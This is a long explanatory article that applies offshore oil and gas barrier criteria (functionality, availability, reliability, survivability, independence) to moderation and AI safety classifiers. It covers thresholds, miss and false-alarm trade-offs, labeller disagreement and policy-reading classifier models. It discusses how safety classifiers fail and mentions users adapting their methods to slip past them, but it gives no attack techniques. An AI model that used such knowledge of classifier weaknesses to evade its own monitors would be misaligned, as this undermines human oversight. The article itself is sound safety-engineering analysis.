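# Offshore barrier performance criteria applied to moderation and safety classifiers

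## Offshore performance standards and safety classifiers

In the offshore oil and gas industry, a performance standard is a written statement of what a safety measure must do and how reliably. Operators write separate standards for the firewater pumps, the emergency shutdown system, and the shelter where the crew waits out a fire. A safety classifier is a machine-learned model that scores content for harm, together with a rule that acts on the score. Social media platforms run classifiers on uploads, and AI companies run them on people's requests to language models and on the models' answers.

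Offshore safety barriers and safety classifiers are both meant to protect people from hazards. For some thirty years, offshore operators have described their barriers in terms of functionality, availability, reliability, survivability and independence. These criteria were not designed for learned models. How well they fit depends on what each one means offshore and on how a classifier works.

### From Piper Alpha to the safety case

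On 6 July 1988, condensate, a light, flammable liquid that separates from natural gas, leaked and ignited on Piper Alpha, a production platform in the UK North Sea. The first explosion knocked out the main power supply and the control room, so the crew lost much of their ability to fight the accident. The explosions and fires killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led a 13-month inquiry and issued 106 recommendations (Vielvoye, 1990).

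Some of Cullen's findings concerned management. In remarks made 25 years later and recorded in Drilling Contractor's *Drilling Ahead*, he listed the lack of any procedure for shift hand-overs, poor training, and a permit-to-work system that people often ignored. He also thought that the narrowly prescriptive regulations kept by the Department of Energy, then the offshore safety regulator, had held back offshore safety by "many years", according to The Independent. A prescriptive rule names the equipment that an operator must install. Worth, a North Sea safety engineer, recalls in the slides *SECEs* that the official guidance of the time ran to 611 pages, with chapters on subjects from foundations to helicopter landing areas. An operator could follow such guidance closely without working out what might go wrong on its own platform.

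Cullen's remedy was the safety case, a document in which the company shows that it has identified the hazards that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and taken measures to control them. In the passages of the inquiry report that Worth reproduces, the safety case is meant first to assure the company itself and second to demonstrate this to the regulator. The government accepted the recommendations, moved enforcement to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and brought in safety case regulations in 1992. Operators then submitted around 250 safety cases, and an existing installation without an accepted one by 30 November 1995 had to stop operating. Both figures come from *HSE Assessment of Explosion Risk Analysis in Offshore Safety Cases* (1995) by Brighton, Feamley and Brearley, three HSE staff who took part in the assessment.

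New regulations on fire, explosion and emergency response followed in 1995. They implemented Cullen's nineteenth recommendation, which called for rules that set goals and let the operator choose how to meet them. HSE's *Prevention of fire and explosion, and emergency response on offshore installations* (2016), the code of practice for those regulations, describes them as "broad goals rather than specific requirements". By March 1996 the government had introduced four new sets of offshore regulations since the inquiry, according to Hansard (1996), the record of Parliament.

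Someone still has to decide how much water a goal such as "protect people from fire" requires, on which deck, and within how many seconds. The 1995 regulations therefore require operators to set performance standards for their protective measures. Brighton and colleagues regard these standards as the essential link between the argument in the safety case and actual safety on the platform.

### Barriers, bow ties and safety critical elements

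Regulators use different terms for what a performance standard describes. The Petroleum Safety Authority (PSA), then the Norwegian regulator, used the term "barrier". Its *Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017) defines a barrier as a measure that detects a developing accident, stops it from developing, or limits the harm. The Australian regulator, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA), uses the broader term "control measure", which includes design choices that remove a hazard altogether. PSA treats safe basic design separately and uses "barrier" only for measures that act once something has started to go wrong.

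In PSA's example of a gas leak, detectors pick up the gas, and the system automatically cuts off ignition sources and shuts down production. An operator in the control room can then release the pressure manually. The detectors and valves are technical elements of the barrier, the operator is an organisational element, and the operator's actions are operational elements. PSA summarises the three types of element with the question "who does what with which equipment?"

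Engineers often draw such arrangements as a bow tie, with the unwanted event, here the release of gas, at the knot. Possible causes, such as corrosion or a botched repair, are on the left, each joined to the knot by a line on which the engineer marks the barriers that should prevent the event. Possible consequences are on the right, with the barriers that should limit the damage after the event: detection, shutdown, firewater and evacuation. NOPSEMA's *Control measures and performance standards* (2025), a guidance note for operators, calls the left-hand measures proactive or preventative and the right-hand ones reactive or mitigating. The diagram makes it easy to see where a line has only one barrier.

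Britain's *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* define "safety and environmental-critical elements", which most engineers shorten to safety critical elements. A part of an installation qualifies if its failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or if one of its purposes is to prevent a major accident or limit the effects. A pipe full of gas qualifies on the first ground and a fire pump on the second. The definition extends to plant "including computer programmes", so both the shutdown valves and the logic that controls them are safety critical elements.

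Software is already familiar in this system, but a classifier is new in that nobody wrote its logic. An engineer can check shutdown logic against a cause-and-effect chart, which lists what should happen for each input, but no such chart exists for a model that learned from examples.

Australian law defines a performance standard as the level of performance, set by the operator, required of a person, procedure, machine or whole system that is relied on to control the risk of a major accident. The operator must justify the standard and then meet it. NOPSEMA wants standards to be specific and, wherever possible, quantitative, and advises starting with an aim. For example, a gas detection system might be meant to detect gas or, more narrowly, to detect gas above the concentration at which it can explode. The two aims lead to different detectors and alarm settings.

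A standard also has to change when an installation moves from design to operation, from specifying what engineers should build to specifying how the crew will show that the equipment still performs. Richardson and Bowker, two consultants who draft such standards, report in *Assurance and Verification Practitioner's Guide* that they found operators still using the design version unaltered during operation, in at least one case for several years.

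### The criteria and their variants

NOPSEMA's guidance note lists six aspects of a control measure for which an operator may need to set a standard, and it adds that not all of them will apply to every measure.

Functionality is what the measure must do to achieve the required reduction in risk. For a firewater system, the standard would state the quantity of water, the delivery rate per square metre and the time from the start of the fire until water reaches it. For an emergency shutdown system, the main figure is usually a time. A standard from about 2019 that Worth reproduces requires full isolation less than 60 seconds after the hazard is detected, except for one valve with a two-minute timer in its logic.

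Availability is the percentage of time that a measure can perform its function, including time on standby. A firewater pump that is available for 8,585 hours in a year has 98% availability.

Reliability is the probability that the measure, at any given time, will keep operating correctly for a further stated period. NOPSEMA distinguishes it from availability using the example of a recurrent fault. If the maintenance crew repairs the fault faster, downtime falls and availability improves, but the equipment breaks down as often as before. Richardson and Bowker instead define reliability as how likely the element is to perform on demand. The first definition suits a pump that must run for hours, and the second suits a valve that must close once. Engineers use both, so readers need to know which one a reliability figure is based on.

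Survivability is whether the measure can withstand a damaging event such as a fire or explosion. It matters for systems that must work after an accident begins, including the emergency shutdown system, fire protection and the means of escape. The example in the guidance is the temporary refuge, the part of the accommodation where people shelter, which must keep its integrity for one hour. Gas detectors in its air intakes shut down the ventilation, its doors have gas-tight seals, and fire protection on its outer walls shields it if the gas ignites.

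Dependency is how far a measure relies on other systems. NOPSEMA's account of blowdown, the emergency release of pressure from process equipment, gives an example. On one floating production vessel, the target is to reduce the pressure to 6.5 bar above atmospheric within 12 minutes. The system can miss that target even when its own valves work, if the shutdown valves that isolate the section leak and let more gas in. NOPSEMA warns that it may be wrong to count measures as separate protections if one failure can disable several of them, or if the failure of one is likely to cause another to fail.

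The sixth aspect, compatibility, is how a new measure interacts with other controls and the rest of the facility. For example, a revised wiring standard that leaves an installation with two cable colour schemes in the same system creates a new chance of error.

This list is one of several. The guide that the UK industry prepared in the mid-1990s, as Brighton and colleagues summarise it, had only three criteria: functionality, availability and survivability. It defined availability as the probability that the system is available to perform when required, and did not treat reliability separately. Early practice under the 1995 regulations soon added reliability, making four criteria abbreviated to FARS. Worth connects the acronym with a newspaper advertorial by the consultancy DNV Technica, headed "No need to FEAR PFEER!" after the abbreviated name of the regulations. HSE reviewed the independent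 checking of safety critical elements between 2004 and 2007 and concluded that it was not delivering the expected benefits. The cross-industry body Step Change in Safety responded with a guide that recommended FARSI, where, Richardson and Bowker explain, the I stands for interaction. In the Energy Institute's *Guidelines for management of safety critical elements (SCEs)* (2020), it stands for "interactions and dependencies".

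Norway divides barrier performance differently. Its regulator, PSA (now called Havtil), names three properties: functionality, the barrier's effect on the course of events; integrity, its ability to be in place and intact at all times; and robustness, which includes surviving the accident and coping with situations that differ somewhat from those the designers had in mind. Independence is a separate rule about the whole set of barriers. Havtil explains in its guideline to the regulations that a single fault or incident should not be able to impair several important barriers at once.

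| What the criterion concerns | FARS | Energy Institute | NOPSEMA | PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the barrier must do | Functionality | Functionality | Functionality | Functionality |
| Whether it is ready | Availability | Availability | Availability | Integrity |
| Whether it then works | Reliability | Reliability | Reliability | Integrity (loosely) |
| Whether it lasts through the accident | Survivability | Survivability | Survivability | Robustness |
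| Whether it relies on, or fails with, others | – | Interactions and dependencies | Dependency | A separate rule on independence |
| Whether it suits the rest of the facility | – | Interactions, in part | Compatibility | – |
| Whether it copes with unplanned conditions | – | – | – | Robustness |

The alignment is approximate. In the fifth row, NOPSEMA itself uses two terms in the same document, "independence" in its opening list of core concepts and "dependency" in describing what a performance standard should contain. These are opposite ways of describing the same relation. A barrier with few dependencies is more likely to be independent of its neighbours, though two barriers that never interact can still share a weakness. The last row matters for classifiers because people who try to get content past them change their methods on purpose, whereas a shutdown valve handles much the same fluids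 year after year. Of these lists, only the Norwegian one includes unplanned conditions among its named properties.

### How a safety classifier works

Suppose a platform forbids credible threats of violence. To build a classifier for this rule, its engineers collect many posts and have people label each one as violating or harmless. A training procedure then adjusts a model's internal numbers until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The trained model can then score posts that no one has labelled.

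When a user submits a new post, the system converts the text into numbers, from which the model computes a score, for example between 0 and 1. A higher score means the post more closely resembles the violating examples. A score of 0.9 means that nine out of ten such posts are violating only if someone has checked the scores against outcomes and corrected them. Software then compares the score with a threshold that people have chosen. If the score is above the threshold, a rule determines whether the system blocks the post, holds it for a human reviewer, or publishes it but shows it to fewer people. Finally, the system logs the time, score, model version, threshold and action, which people need to work out later how the classifier performed.

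The safeguard includes the threshold and the action rule as well as the model. Two companies could run the same model and get very different protection if one blocks posts at a score of 0.5 and the other only sends posts scoring above 0.9 to a queue.

An online platform usually runs the classifier after a user submits content and before it is published. Another common check compares the file with a database of material that reviewers have already identified as illegal. This finds known items and their near copies, while the classifier is meant to recognise new ones. After publication, users can report content, reviewers can remove it, and the platform can run classifiers again on posts that are spreading fast.

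Classifiers have two natural positions around a language model. An input classifier scores the user's request before the model answers. An output classifier scores the answer, either when it is complete or piece by piece while the user is reading it. In the second case, the user may see part of a harmful answer before the system stops it. Developers also train the language model itself to refuse dangerous requests. That training is a separate safeguard, and it has no score or threshold for an operator to adjust.

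### Misses and false alarms

A small example can define the two ways a classifier can be wrong. A classifier scores ten posts. Four are real threats, with scores of 0.95, 0.81, 0.62 and 0.34. The other six are harmless, with scores of 0.71, 0.40, 0.22, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.03. The harmless post that scored 0.71 might be a line from a crime novel.

With the threshold at 0.5, the system flags three of the threats and the crime novel. The miss rate is the share of violating items that the running classifier fails to flag, here one in four, or 25%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here one in six, or about 17%.

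Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches all four threats, which cuts the miss rate to zero, but it also flags two of the six harmless posts, which doubles the false alarm rate to 33%. Raising it to 0.75 eliminates the false alarms but increases the miss rate to 50%. No threshold classifies all ten posts correctly, because one harmless post scores higher than two of the threats. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a better model or better information about each post.

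The two rates have different denominators, and neither gives the share of flagged posts that are harmless. In the example, at a threshold of 0.5, that share is one in four. If the platform received 4,000 harmless posts for every four threats and the error rates stayed the same, the system would still catch three threats, but it would also flag about 670 harmless posts. On a real platform, where violating content is rare, a false alarm rate that looks small can overwhelm reviewers with harmless posts.

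### One classifier on a bow tie

The central event in a simple bow tie diagram for a video platform's upload classifier is that a video inciting violence becomes public.

| Causes | Barriers before the event | Event | Barriers after the event | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user uploads a new video; a user re-uploads a removed one in altered form | Matching against known material; upload classifier; human review of held videos | The video becomes public | User reports; removal by reviewers; limits on sharing | Viewers copy the violence; the people targeted come to harm |

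This classifier is not legally a safety critical element, because British law defines the term in relation to accidents on an offshore installation. It does match the second of the two grounds, since its purpose is to prevent the event or limit its effects. The first ground fits less well, because a gas pipe that fails can itself start the accident, whereas a classifier that fails only lets through a video that somebody else made. The classifier also passes PSA's test for a barrier element, because it has a specific role in the barrier and somebody can set verifiable requirements for it. The platform's written content policy would not pass, because PSA counts a procedure as a useful aid and not as a barrier element.

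In PSA's terms, the classifier is an active barrier that works automatically. PSA normally prefers passive barriers, such as steel firewalls, which need no activation. It ranks automatic barriers next, and those that require a person to act last. PSA describes automatic systems as strong when many signals need processing quickly and weak in situations their designers did not foresee, which also fits classifiers quite well.

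The classifier's position on the diagram depends on where the operator draws the knot. If the same model scanned videos that were already public, it would move to the right-hand side and need a different performance standard. Before publication, the classifier can take a minute to check a video, though the uploader may get a little impatient. After publication, more people see the video every minute, so the standard would need to limit the time from publication to removal, much as the firewater standard limits the time from the start of the fire to the arrival of water.

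## How the criteria were adapted for procedures, people and cyberattacks

Offshore operators also rely on measures other than equipment, such as rules about who may weld near a gas line, crews trained to respond to an alarm, and defences against hackers. Regulators expect performance standards for these as well, so the industry has had to decide what availability or survivability means for them. Its attempts are a useful precedent for classifiers, partly because some worked better than others.

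### Permits and competence

Under a permit-to-work system, an authorised person must issue a permit before anyone does a hazardous job such as welding, isolating electrical equipment or entering a confined space. People on Piper Alpha often ignored a system of this kind. NOPSEMA uses the permit system to show how its criteria apply to an administrative control. According to the guidance note, the principles are the same as for equipment, and the standard must still be verifiable.

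For a permit system, the functionality criterion is a list of conditions. The system must be in writing and cover all work at the facility, including diving and work over water. Authorised people must issue the permits and supervise the work, and everyone who uses the system must be competent to do so. An inspector can answer most of these points yes or no, whereas a firewater standard specifies quantities and times.

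NOPSEMA treats the availability of a management system as a question of whether it is fully in place during a transition, rather than as a percentage. A facility that is new, has changed operator or has just arrived in Australian waters may not yet have its full system. The operator should not carry out work that the permit system is meant to control until that system is running.

Reliability is the criterion that changes most. For a pump, the usual measure is the mean time between failures. For the permit system, NOPSEMA relates reliability to how far the workforce complies, which the operator checks by audit. The reliability criteria in the standard determine how often the audits take place, and if part of the system has failed, the operator should review that frequency and increase it if necessary. Compliance is harder to interpret than a pump's failure rate because, unlike pump failures,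 it can depend on how much the crew wants to finish a job. If an auditor finds valid permits for 95 jobs out of 100, the other five may be the rushed jobs on which a permit mattered most.

The dependency criterion is easy to apply, since the permit system relies on training and competency management. For compatibility, the shift roster must ensure that someone with authority to issue permits is on duty. The example has no survivability requirement, presumably because a permit system is mainly used before an accident.

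NOPSEMA's other example, a system for assuring competence, follows the list of criteria less closely. NOPSEMA warns in the guidance note that a single test or examination in a training environment cannot assure competence. It describes competence as actual performance over time, at work or in a valid simulation of work, including the ability to apply knowledge and skill to unforeseen circumstances. The suggested standards are more modest. They cover recognised qualifications, deadlines for training, the percentage of assessments completed at set intervals, emergency drills, minimum crew numbers and the number of non-conformities. An operator could meet most of them and still have control room staff who handle an unfamiliar emergency badly. The warning about tests applies fairly well to classifiers, because a score on a fixed set of examples before launch is also the result of a single examination.

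### People and tasks as barrier elements

Norwegian regulation goes further, because PSA treats people (organisational elements) and their actions (operational elements) as parts of the barrier. Each element needs its own performance requirements. For safe evacuation, the requirement for the whole function might be a time limit for getting everyone off. Technical requirements might cover the capacity of the means of evacuation and whether people can hear the alarms. Organisational requirements might cover how often personnel take part in drills, and operational requirements might cover when to give the warning and who should respond.

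PSA also adapts its three properties to people. Functionality might mean specific competences and participation in training, integrity might mean availability and mobilisation time, and robustness might mean having competent deputies for key roles. Requirements can be qualitative, because attending a course does not prove that a person learned the material.

Hauge and Øien (2016), of the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, attempted a fuller adaptation in *Guidance for barrier management in the petroleum industry*. They took sixteen types of requirement from PSA's documents and considered whether each made sense for personnel and for written procedures. They describe the result as a subjective screening. The table shows part of it alongside NOPSEMA's permit example.

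| Criterion | Permit to work (NOPSEMA) | Personnel (Hauge and Øien) | Written procedures (Hauge and Øien) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Covers all work; authorised people issue permits and supervise | Specific competence; criteria for action; response time | – |
| Availability | In place before the work begins | Enough people in each role, with substitutes | At hand where the crew needs them |
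| Reliability | Workforce compliance, checked by audit | Possibly relevant for certain tasks | Correct and up to date |
| Survivability | – | In theory, a substitute if someone is incapacitated | In theory, laminated pages |
| Independence | Relies on training and competency management | – | – |

Survivability adapted least well of the criteria. Hauge and Øien's overview lists it as a main property only for technical elements. The substitute and the laminated pages are sensible precautions, but neither is much like their technical example, a wall that must withstand an explosion pressure of 0.7 bar above atmospheric.

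Experts also disagree about what an operational element is. PSA means the action itself, not the procedure that describes it. Hauge and Øien do count procedures, but only those that someone needs "there and then" to carry out the task, such as a checklist for starting up a subsea well. By their definition, a platform's content policy could qualify if a reviewer had to consult it while deciding on a post. The operator needs to settle this before writing the standard, because the performance requirements are set for each element.

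Hauge and Øien allow indirect requirements when an element's performance cannot be measured directly. These requirements cover performance-influencing factors, the industry's term for conditions that affect how well an element works, such as training, workload and experience. The quality of a classifier's training examples would be one such factor. Good examples make a low miss rate more likely, but an operator can only know the rate by measuring it.

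Practice lags behind the guidance. Drawing on their experience as human factors inspectors at HSE, Bunn, Dunford and Marshall (2025) report in *Understanding and managing the non-technical elements of the major accident barrier model* that UK offshore operators generally have mature arrangements for checking equipment against performance standards. However, operators commonly have not formalised the idea of a performance standard for personnel, and they generally lack standards for safety-related tasks. Most operators' management systems do not explain how to design a standard for a task or what criteria to include. Inspection reports from Norway showed similar gaps, even though Norwegian regulations name all three types of element.

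The inspectors recommend a 2016 white paper by the Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors on what a standard for human performance should contain. Such a standard should name the threat and the people who detect, decide and act. It should also state the competence they need, the time they have, the limits of acceptable performance, and the operations that matter most to the barrier. The inspectors argue that a barrier element without a performance standard loses credibility and may in practice be only a more general "safeguard".

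### SINTEF's method for cybersecurity

A cyberattack on a platform's control system can damage equipment and injure people. In *Cybersecurity Barriers and Performance Requirements*, Øien, Jaatun and Thieme (2025) looked mainly at two companies that had added cybersecurity standards to their existing 20 to 25 safety performance standards. The companies had taken very different approaches, and their new standards covered cybersecurity measures in general, not just barriers. The three SINTEF researchers therefore developed a common nine-step method.

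The operator chooses a cybersecurity standard and extracts its requirements (step 1), classifies them (step 2) and selects those that concern barriers (step 3). It turns these into barrier functions and elements (step 4) and keeps those relevant to the facility (step 5). It then adds verifiable performance requirements (step 6) and adapts them to the facility and its zones, since some zones may need stronger protection than others (step 7). During operation, it regularly checks that the barriers meet their performance requirements (step 8) and that the facility meets all the cybersecurity requirements, including those that do not concern barriers (step 9).

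The classification in step 2 has three categories, and a requirement can belong to more than one. Some measures are part of normal operation and help the operator keep control. Barriers help the operator regain control after something abnormal happens. Performance-influencing factors affect how well the barriers work. Øien and colleagues apply this scheme to computers by treating the flow of information as the counterpart of the flow of energy. A normal flow of information corresponds to gas staying in its pipes, and an abnormal flow calls for barriers.

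The researchers' example is malware protection under IEC 62443, an international standard for industrial control systems. Checking components and portable media for known malware before use is part of normal operation. Software that detects malware and prevents it from running is a barrier. Testing and installing that software and its updated malware signatures is a performance-influencing factor. In the two parts of the standard they examined, the researchers judged that 34 of 87 requirements and 28 of 51 system requirements concerned barriers.

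*A Barrier-based Approach to Cyber Security in Critical Infrastructures* (2023), an earlier SINTEF article, sorts common security measures in the same way. Anti-virus software and intrusion detection can be barriers, while access control is part of normal operation because it also prevents innocent mistakes by employees. Patching, or installing software fixes, is a performance-influencing factor.

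In this scheme, an upload classifier seems to fit better as a barrier than as part of normal operation, because it exists for the abnormal case in which somebody has already submitted a violating item. Like malware protection, it detects harmful material and stops it from taking effect. It could also count as normal operation, because it checks every item before publication, much as a technician checks a memory stick before use. If the classifier is a barrier, retraining the model would be a performance-influencing factor, like updating malware signatures.

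Øien and colleagues also found that cybersecurity standards often contain requirements "about" a measure (that it must exist) but not requirements "to" it (how well it must perform). A rule that an operator must have malware protection, for example, would permit software that misses most malware. Companies that follow current industry practice meet the general Norwegian rules on cybersecurity, but they do not automatically meet the rule on barriers, which requires verifiable performance. A platform that promises only to "use automated detection" similarly leaves out how well the detection must perform.

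Step 6 is meant to close that gap. In a simplified example, an operator backs up its control system every day and requires the back-up mechanism to be 90% reliable. Someone checks ten back-ups from the last two weeks. The status is green if no more than one has failed, yellow if two to four have, and red if five or more have.

Such a small test is easy to carry out but gives only a rough answer. If back-ups fail independently, a mechanism that is 90% reliable will get a green status about 74% of the time, and one that is 80% reliable will get it about 38% of the time. The operator needs more tests, or results collected over a longer period, to tell the two apart. According to the 2023 article, some companies said they found it harder to verify compliance and assess the condition of their defences than to write cybersecurity requirements.

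### Hazards that adapt

Barrier criteria developed around hazards that do not adapt to the barriers. Gas leaks do not change in response to where the detectors are, so last year's test results are a fair guide to next year's performance, provided the equipment and conditions stay much the same. An attacker who finds a gap in a barrier, however, will use it repeatedly. A failure rate from past tests may then be a poor guide to the next attack, which is a reason to doubt that the criteria belong in security at all.

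PSA nevertheless applies barrier management to security. It argues that security incidents, like accidents, fall outside normal operation, and that barrier principles help to identify, establish and maintain protection more systematically. In its example, three people with limited knowledge but high motivation try to break into a supply base and hide explosives in a basket bound for an offshore facility. The cameras must be good enough to recognise someone who crosses the monitored area at a specified speed, even at night or in fog. Guards must verify an alarm and, where relevant, notify the police within two minutes. PSA considers the same principles "equally relevant for cyber security".

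PSA also describes a principle, balanced security, that takes some account of an intruder's choices. Under this principle, doors, walls and windows should resist intrusion equally, and together the measures should delay an intruder for longer than the guards need to respond. An average resistance would be misleading, since a burglar who can choose will go for the weakest point.

SINTEF's case is partly legal. Øien and colleagues point out that the Norwegian rule on barriers is not restricted to particular types of event, so it covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents. SINTEF also accepts that the hazard changes. The Research Council of Norway's project description, *Cybersecurity Barrier Management*, calls the risk picture in cybersecurity "more dynamic" than for unintended incidents. The project responds by continuously monitoring threats, vulnerabilities and the state of the barriers.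 SINTEF's *Guidance on integrated safety and cybersecurity barrier management* (2025) combines this monitoring with the performance requirements, and a companion report by SINTEF (2025) covers how to use outside intelligence about threats to maintain the barriers.

These are good grounds for setting requirements and checking them often, but they do not provide the predictive value that a failure rate has for a valve. Øien and colleagues illustrate their method with clauses from a standard, not with results from attacks. *A Barrier-based Approach to Cyber Security in Critical Infrastructures* leaves open whether the restricted definition of a barrier used in safety is appropriate for cybersecurity.

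### A yardstick for classifiers

These adaptations show that people can attach the name of a criterion to almost anything, including laminated paper. A comparison with classifiers therefore needs a stricter test. The yardstick from here on is this reference's own, and no regulator or standards body has endorsed it. An analogue is clear if it meets three conditions:

- **Same question.** It must address what the offshore criterion addresses. For reliability, that means whether the barrier works over a stated period or when a demand comes.
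- **Verification.** Someone must be able to check it by measurement or test.
- **Same inference about risk.** The result must support the conclusion that engineers would draw offshore. If a shutdown valve fails on one demand in a hundred, they can estimate how many leaks it will fail to isolate.

SINTEF's back-up requirement meets all three conditions, given enough tests. It concerns whether the mechanism works, the operator can test it, and the failure rate estimates how often a back-up will be missing after an attack, unless the attacker has tampered with the back-ups. Permit-to-work compliance meets the first two conditions but is weaker on the third, because the missing permits may be concentrated in the most dangerous jobs. A criterion that meets only some of the conditions can be carried over only in changed form, if at all.

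## What the classifier must do (functionality)

An offshore functional requirement usually combines an aim, a measured quantity, a set point, a response time and an action. In gas detection, the aim might be to find a leak before the gas can explode, and the measured quantity is the gas concentration in the air. Most detectors send a current of 4 to 20 milliamps, as Lundteigen explains in course notes on fire and gas systems, and a controller compares the value with its set points. Reaching one set point only raises an alarm, while reaching another counts as confirmed detection, after which the controller may shut down the whole facility. Havtil's *§ 32 Fire and gas detection system*, a Norwegian rule, requires quick and reliable detection, followed by automatic actions that limit the consequences.

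The emergency isolation standard that Worth reproduces gives an example response time of less than 60 seconds from detection. The operator checks this by simulating a shutdown and recording how long the valves take to close. A real shutdown between scheduled tests can also count if someone records and investigates it. Because the 60 seconds start at detection, a slow detector could let gas spread for several minutes without breaching this requirement.

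| Part | Gas leak | Safety classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Find gas before it can explode | Find content that violates a written policy |
| Measured quantity | Concentration of gas | Score from the model |
| Set point | A chosen concentration | Threshold |
| Response time | Isolation within 60 seconds of detection | Time from submission to action |
| Action | Alarm, shutdown, isolation | Block, hand-over to another model, demotion or human review |

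NOPSEMA adds that the operator should decide whether a standard covers a single gas detector or the whole detection system, and may need a standard for each. An online platform must likewise decide whether a standard covers the model alone or the model together with its threshold, action rule and reviewers, because the whole system can act too late even when the model is good.

### The policy as the aim

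The classifier's aim has to be a written policy that states what counts as a violation, because "block harmful content" is too vague. The policy's wording matters a great deal. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) compared six definitions of the same harm categories. Four came from published lists of harms. Berlin and Swanda wrote the other two, one a paragraph long and the other a detailed specification with decision rules and worked examples, which ran to more than 300 lines for harassment.

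Two Cisco researchers had one language model label the same 392 conversations several times, changing only the wording of each category's definition. For non-violent crime, which covers everything from copyright infringement to making drugs, any two definitions produced different labels for 20.9% to 58.7% of conversations. For hate speech, which is defined more narrowly, the range was 0.3% to 2.0%.

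A policy also has to specify whether it judges requests or answers, because a harmful request may get a harmless answer. Input and output classifiers therefore need different labels. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) compared labels for requests alone with labels for the same requests paired with the model's answers. On 1,050 pairs, the two kinds of label agreed about 57% to 63% of the time, depending on who judged the pairs. Most of the mismatches were malicious requests that received safe answers. An operator that tested an output classifier against request labels would therefore count many correct decisions as misses.

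OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that most classifiers learn from labelled examples without access to the policy itself. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also learned from examples, although the company generated those from a written set of rules. If an operator changes the policy, such a classifier continues to apply the old version until someone retrains it.

### What replaces the reference gas

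A technician can test a gas detector with a gas of known concentration and compare the reading with the true value. The test gas has to suit the hazard. *Failure to detect dangerous gas/vapour due to incorrect specification of sample tube*, from Britain's HSE, describes a detector that responded to methane, its calibration gas, in less than five seconds. With the substance involved in the incident, the same detector and sample tube took more than 15 minutes to reach 90% of the final reading, because some substances stick to the tube. The laboratory could measure this error because it knew the true concentration.

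No reference instrument exists for "harmful". The nearest substitute is a set of labels from people who have read the policy, and people disagree. Researchers often report their agreement as kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, two annotators agreed on whether a prompt was harmful in 94.4% of 500 cases, with a kappa of 0.82. Kappa was lower, at 0.55, in *Paved with True Intents* (2026), for which researchers chose borderline prompts that a strong classifier had got wrong. It averaged 0.31 in *DisaBench* (2026), where people judged whether model responses about disability were harmful.

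Even experts sometimes disagree about which responses are desirable. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that psychiatrists and psychologists who judged ChatGPT's responses in serious mental health conversations agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time.

Disagreement between experts limits what an accuracy target can mean. If two experts agree on 77% of cases, any yes-or-no verdict on the other 23% must contradict one of them. A classifier's average agreement with the two experts therefore cannot exceed 88.5%. An operator that requires 95% accuracy has to say whose labels count, and it then measures agreement with those people.

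High overall agreement can also hide a large difference on the rare items that matter. Two people and a language model labelled each pair in the set of 1,050, and a variant of kappa for three raters was 0.87. Yet one person marked 161 pairs as harmful and the other marked 103. Measured against the first person's labels, the second person's miss rate is at least 36%, because they marked at most 103 of the 161 pairs.

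Measured false alarm rates are also sensitive to labelling errors. Suppose people have labelled 10,000 test items harmless, ten of them wrongly. A flawless classifier would flag those ten, so its measured false alarm rate would be 0.1%. If a standard required a lower rate, the result would depend as much on the labellers' accuracy as on the classifier's.

Researchers interpret disagreement between annotators as evidence about either the harm categories or the annotators themselves. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), which found that most of the datasets it covered reported no agreement figures, takes the first view. If that is right, a better policy should reduce disagreement. Berlin and Swanda take a similar view, although their own human results are discouraging. Three people who had read the full specification for non-violent crime disagreed on the label for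 30.1% of conversations, compared with 8.4% for three language models given the same document. The people tended to put conversations in a neighbouring category or react to alarming words without applying the decision rules.

The other interpretation is that people have different standards. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts near the boundary between hateful and merely offensive. In 73% of cases where two annotators chose different labels, they highlighted substantially the same words as evidence. They seem to have read the post the same way but applied different thresholds for calling it hateful. Three ways of training a classifier on such labels all failed to recover accuracy on these posts.

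Both interpretations are probably right for different parts of a policy. A clearer rule can settle whether copyright infringement belongs under non-violent crime. An operator can also set how offensive a joke about disability has to be before it counts as harmful. That will make the labels more consistent, but people who disagree with the threshold will still think the classifier is wrong.

### Classifiers that read the policy

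In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that take a policy and a piece of content, reason about whether the content violates the policy, and return both their conclusion and their reasoning. The developer writes the policy and can change it without retraining the models. Several groups have since built similar systems. *SingGuard* (2026) covers images as well as text and lets an operator narrow, expand or replace the default rules at run time. *Jev-Guard* (2026) selects the relevant rules from an editable tree of policies, then classifies the content against them.

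A model can have access to the policy and still apply it incorrectly. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which the models judged each text under several policies at once. The larger model got every policy right for 46.3% of the texts. OpenAI also observed that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform these models.

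Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, set a harder test in *SafePyramid*. They wrote policies for 1,000 conversations at three levels of difficulty and asked models to name every rule that a conversation broke. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules each. The next level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest restated such rules using invented concepts that no model could have seen in training.

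| Share of cases with every violated rule correctly named | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, full policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, full policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These figures are not miss rates, since a system can correctly block a conversation after finding only one of six broken rules. They do suggest that a small model performs poorly on the exception-filled policies that real organisations write. Giving the model one rule at a time and the relevant context recovered most of the performance lost on exceptions. A common error was to match a keyword and overlook who was speaking. For example, GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement that the chatbot had quoted or denied as one the chatbot endorsed.

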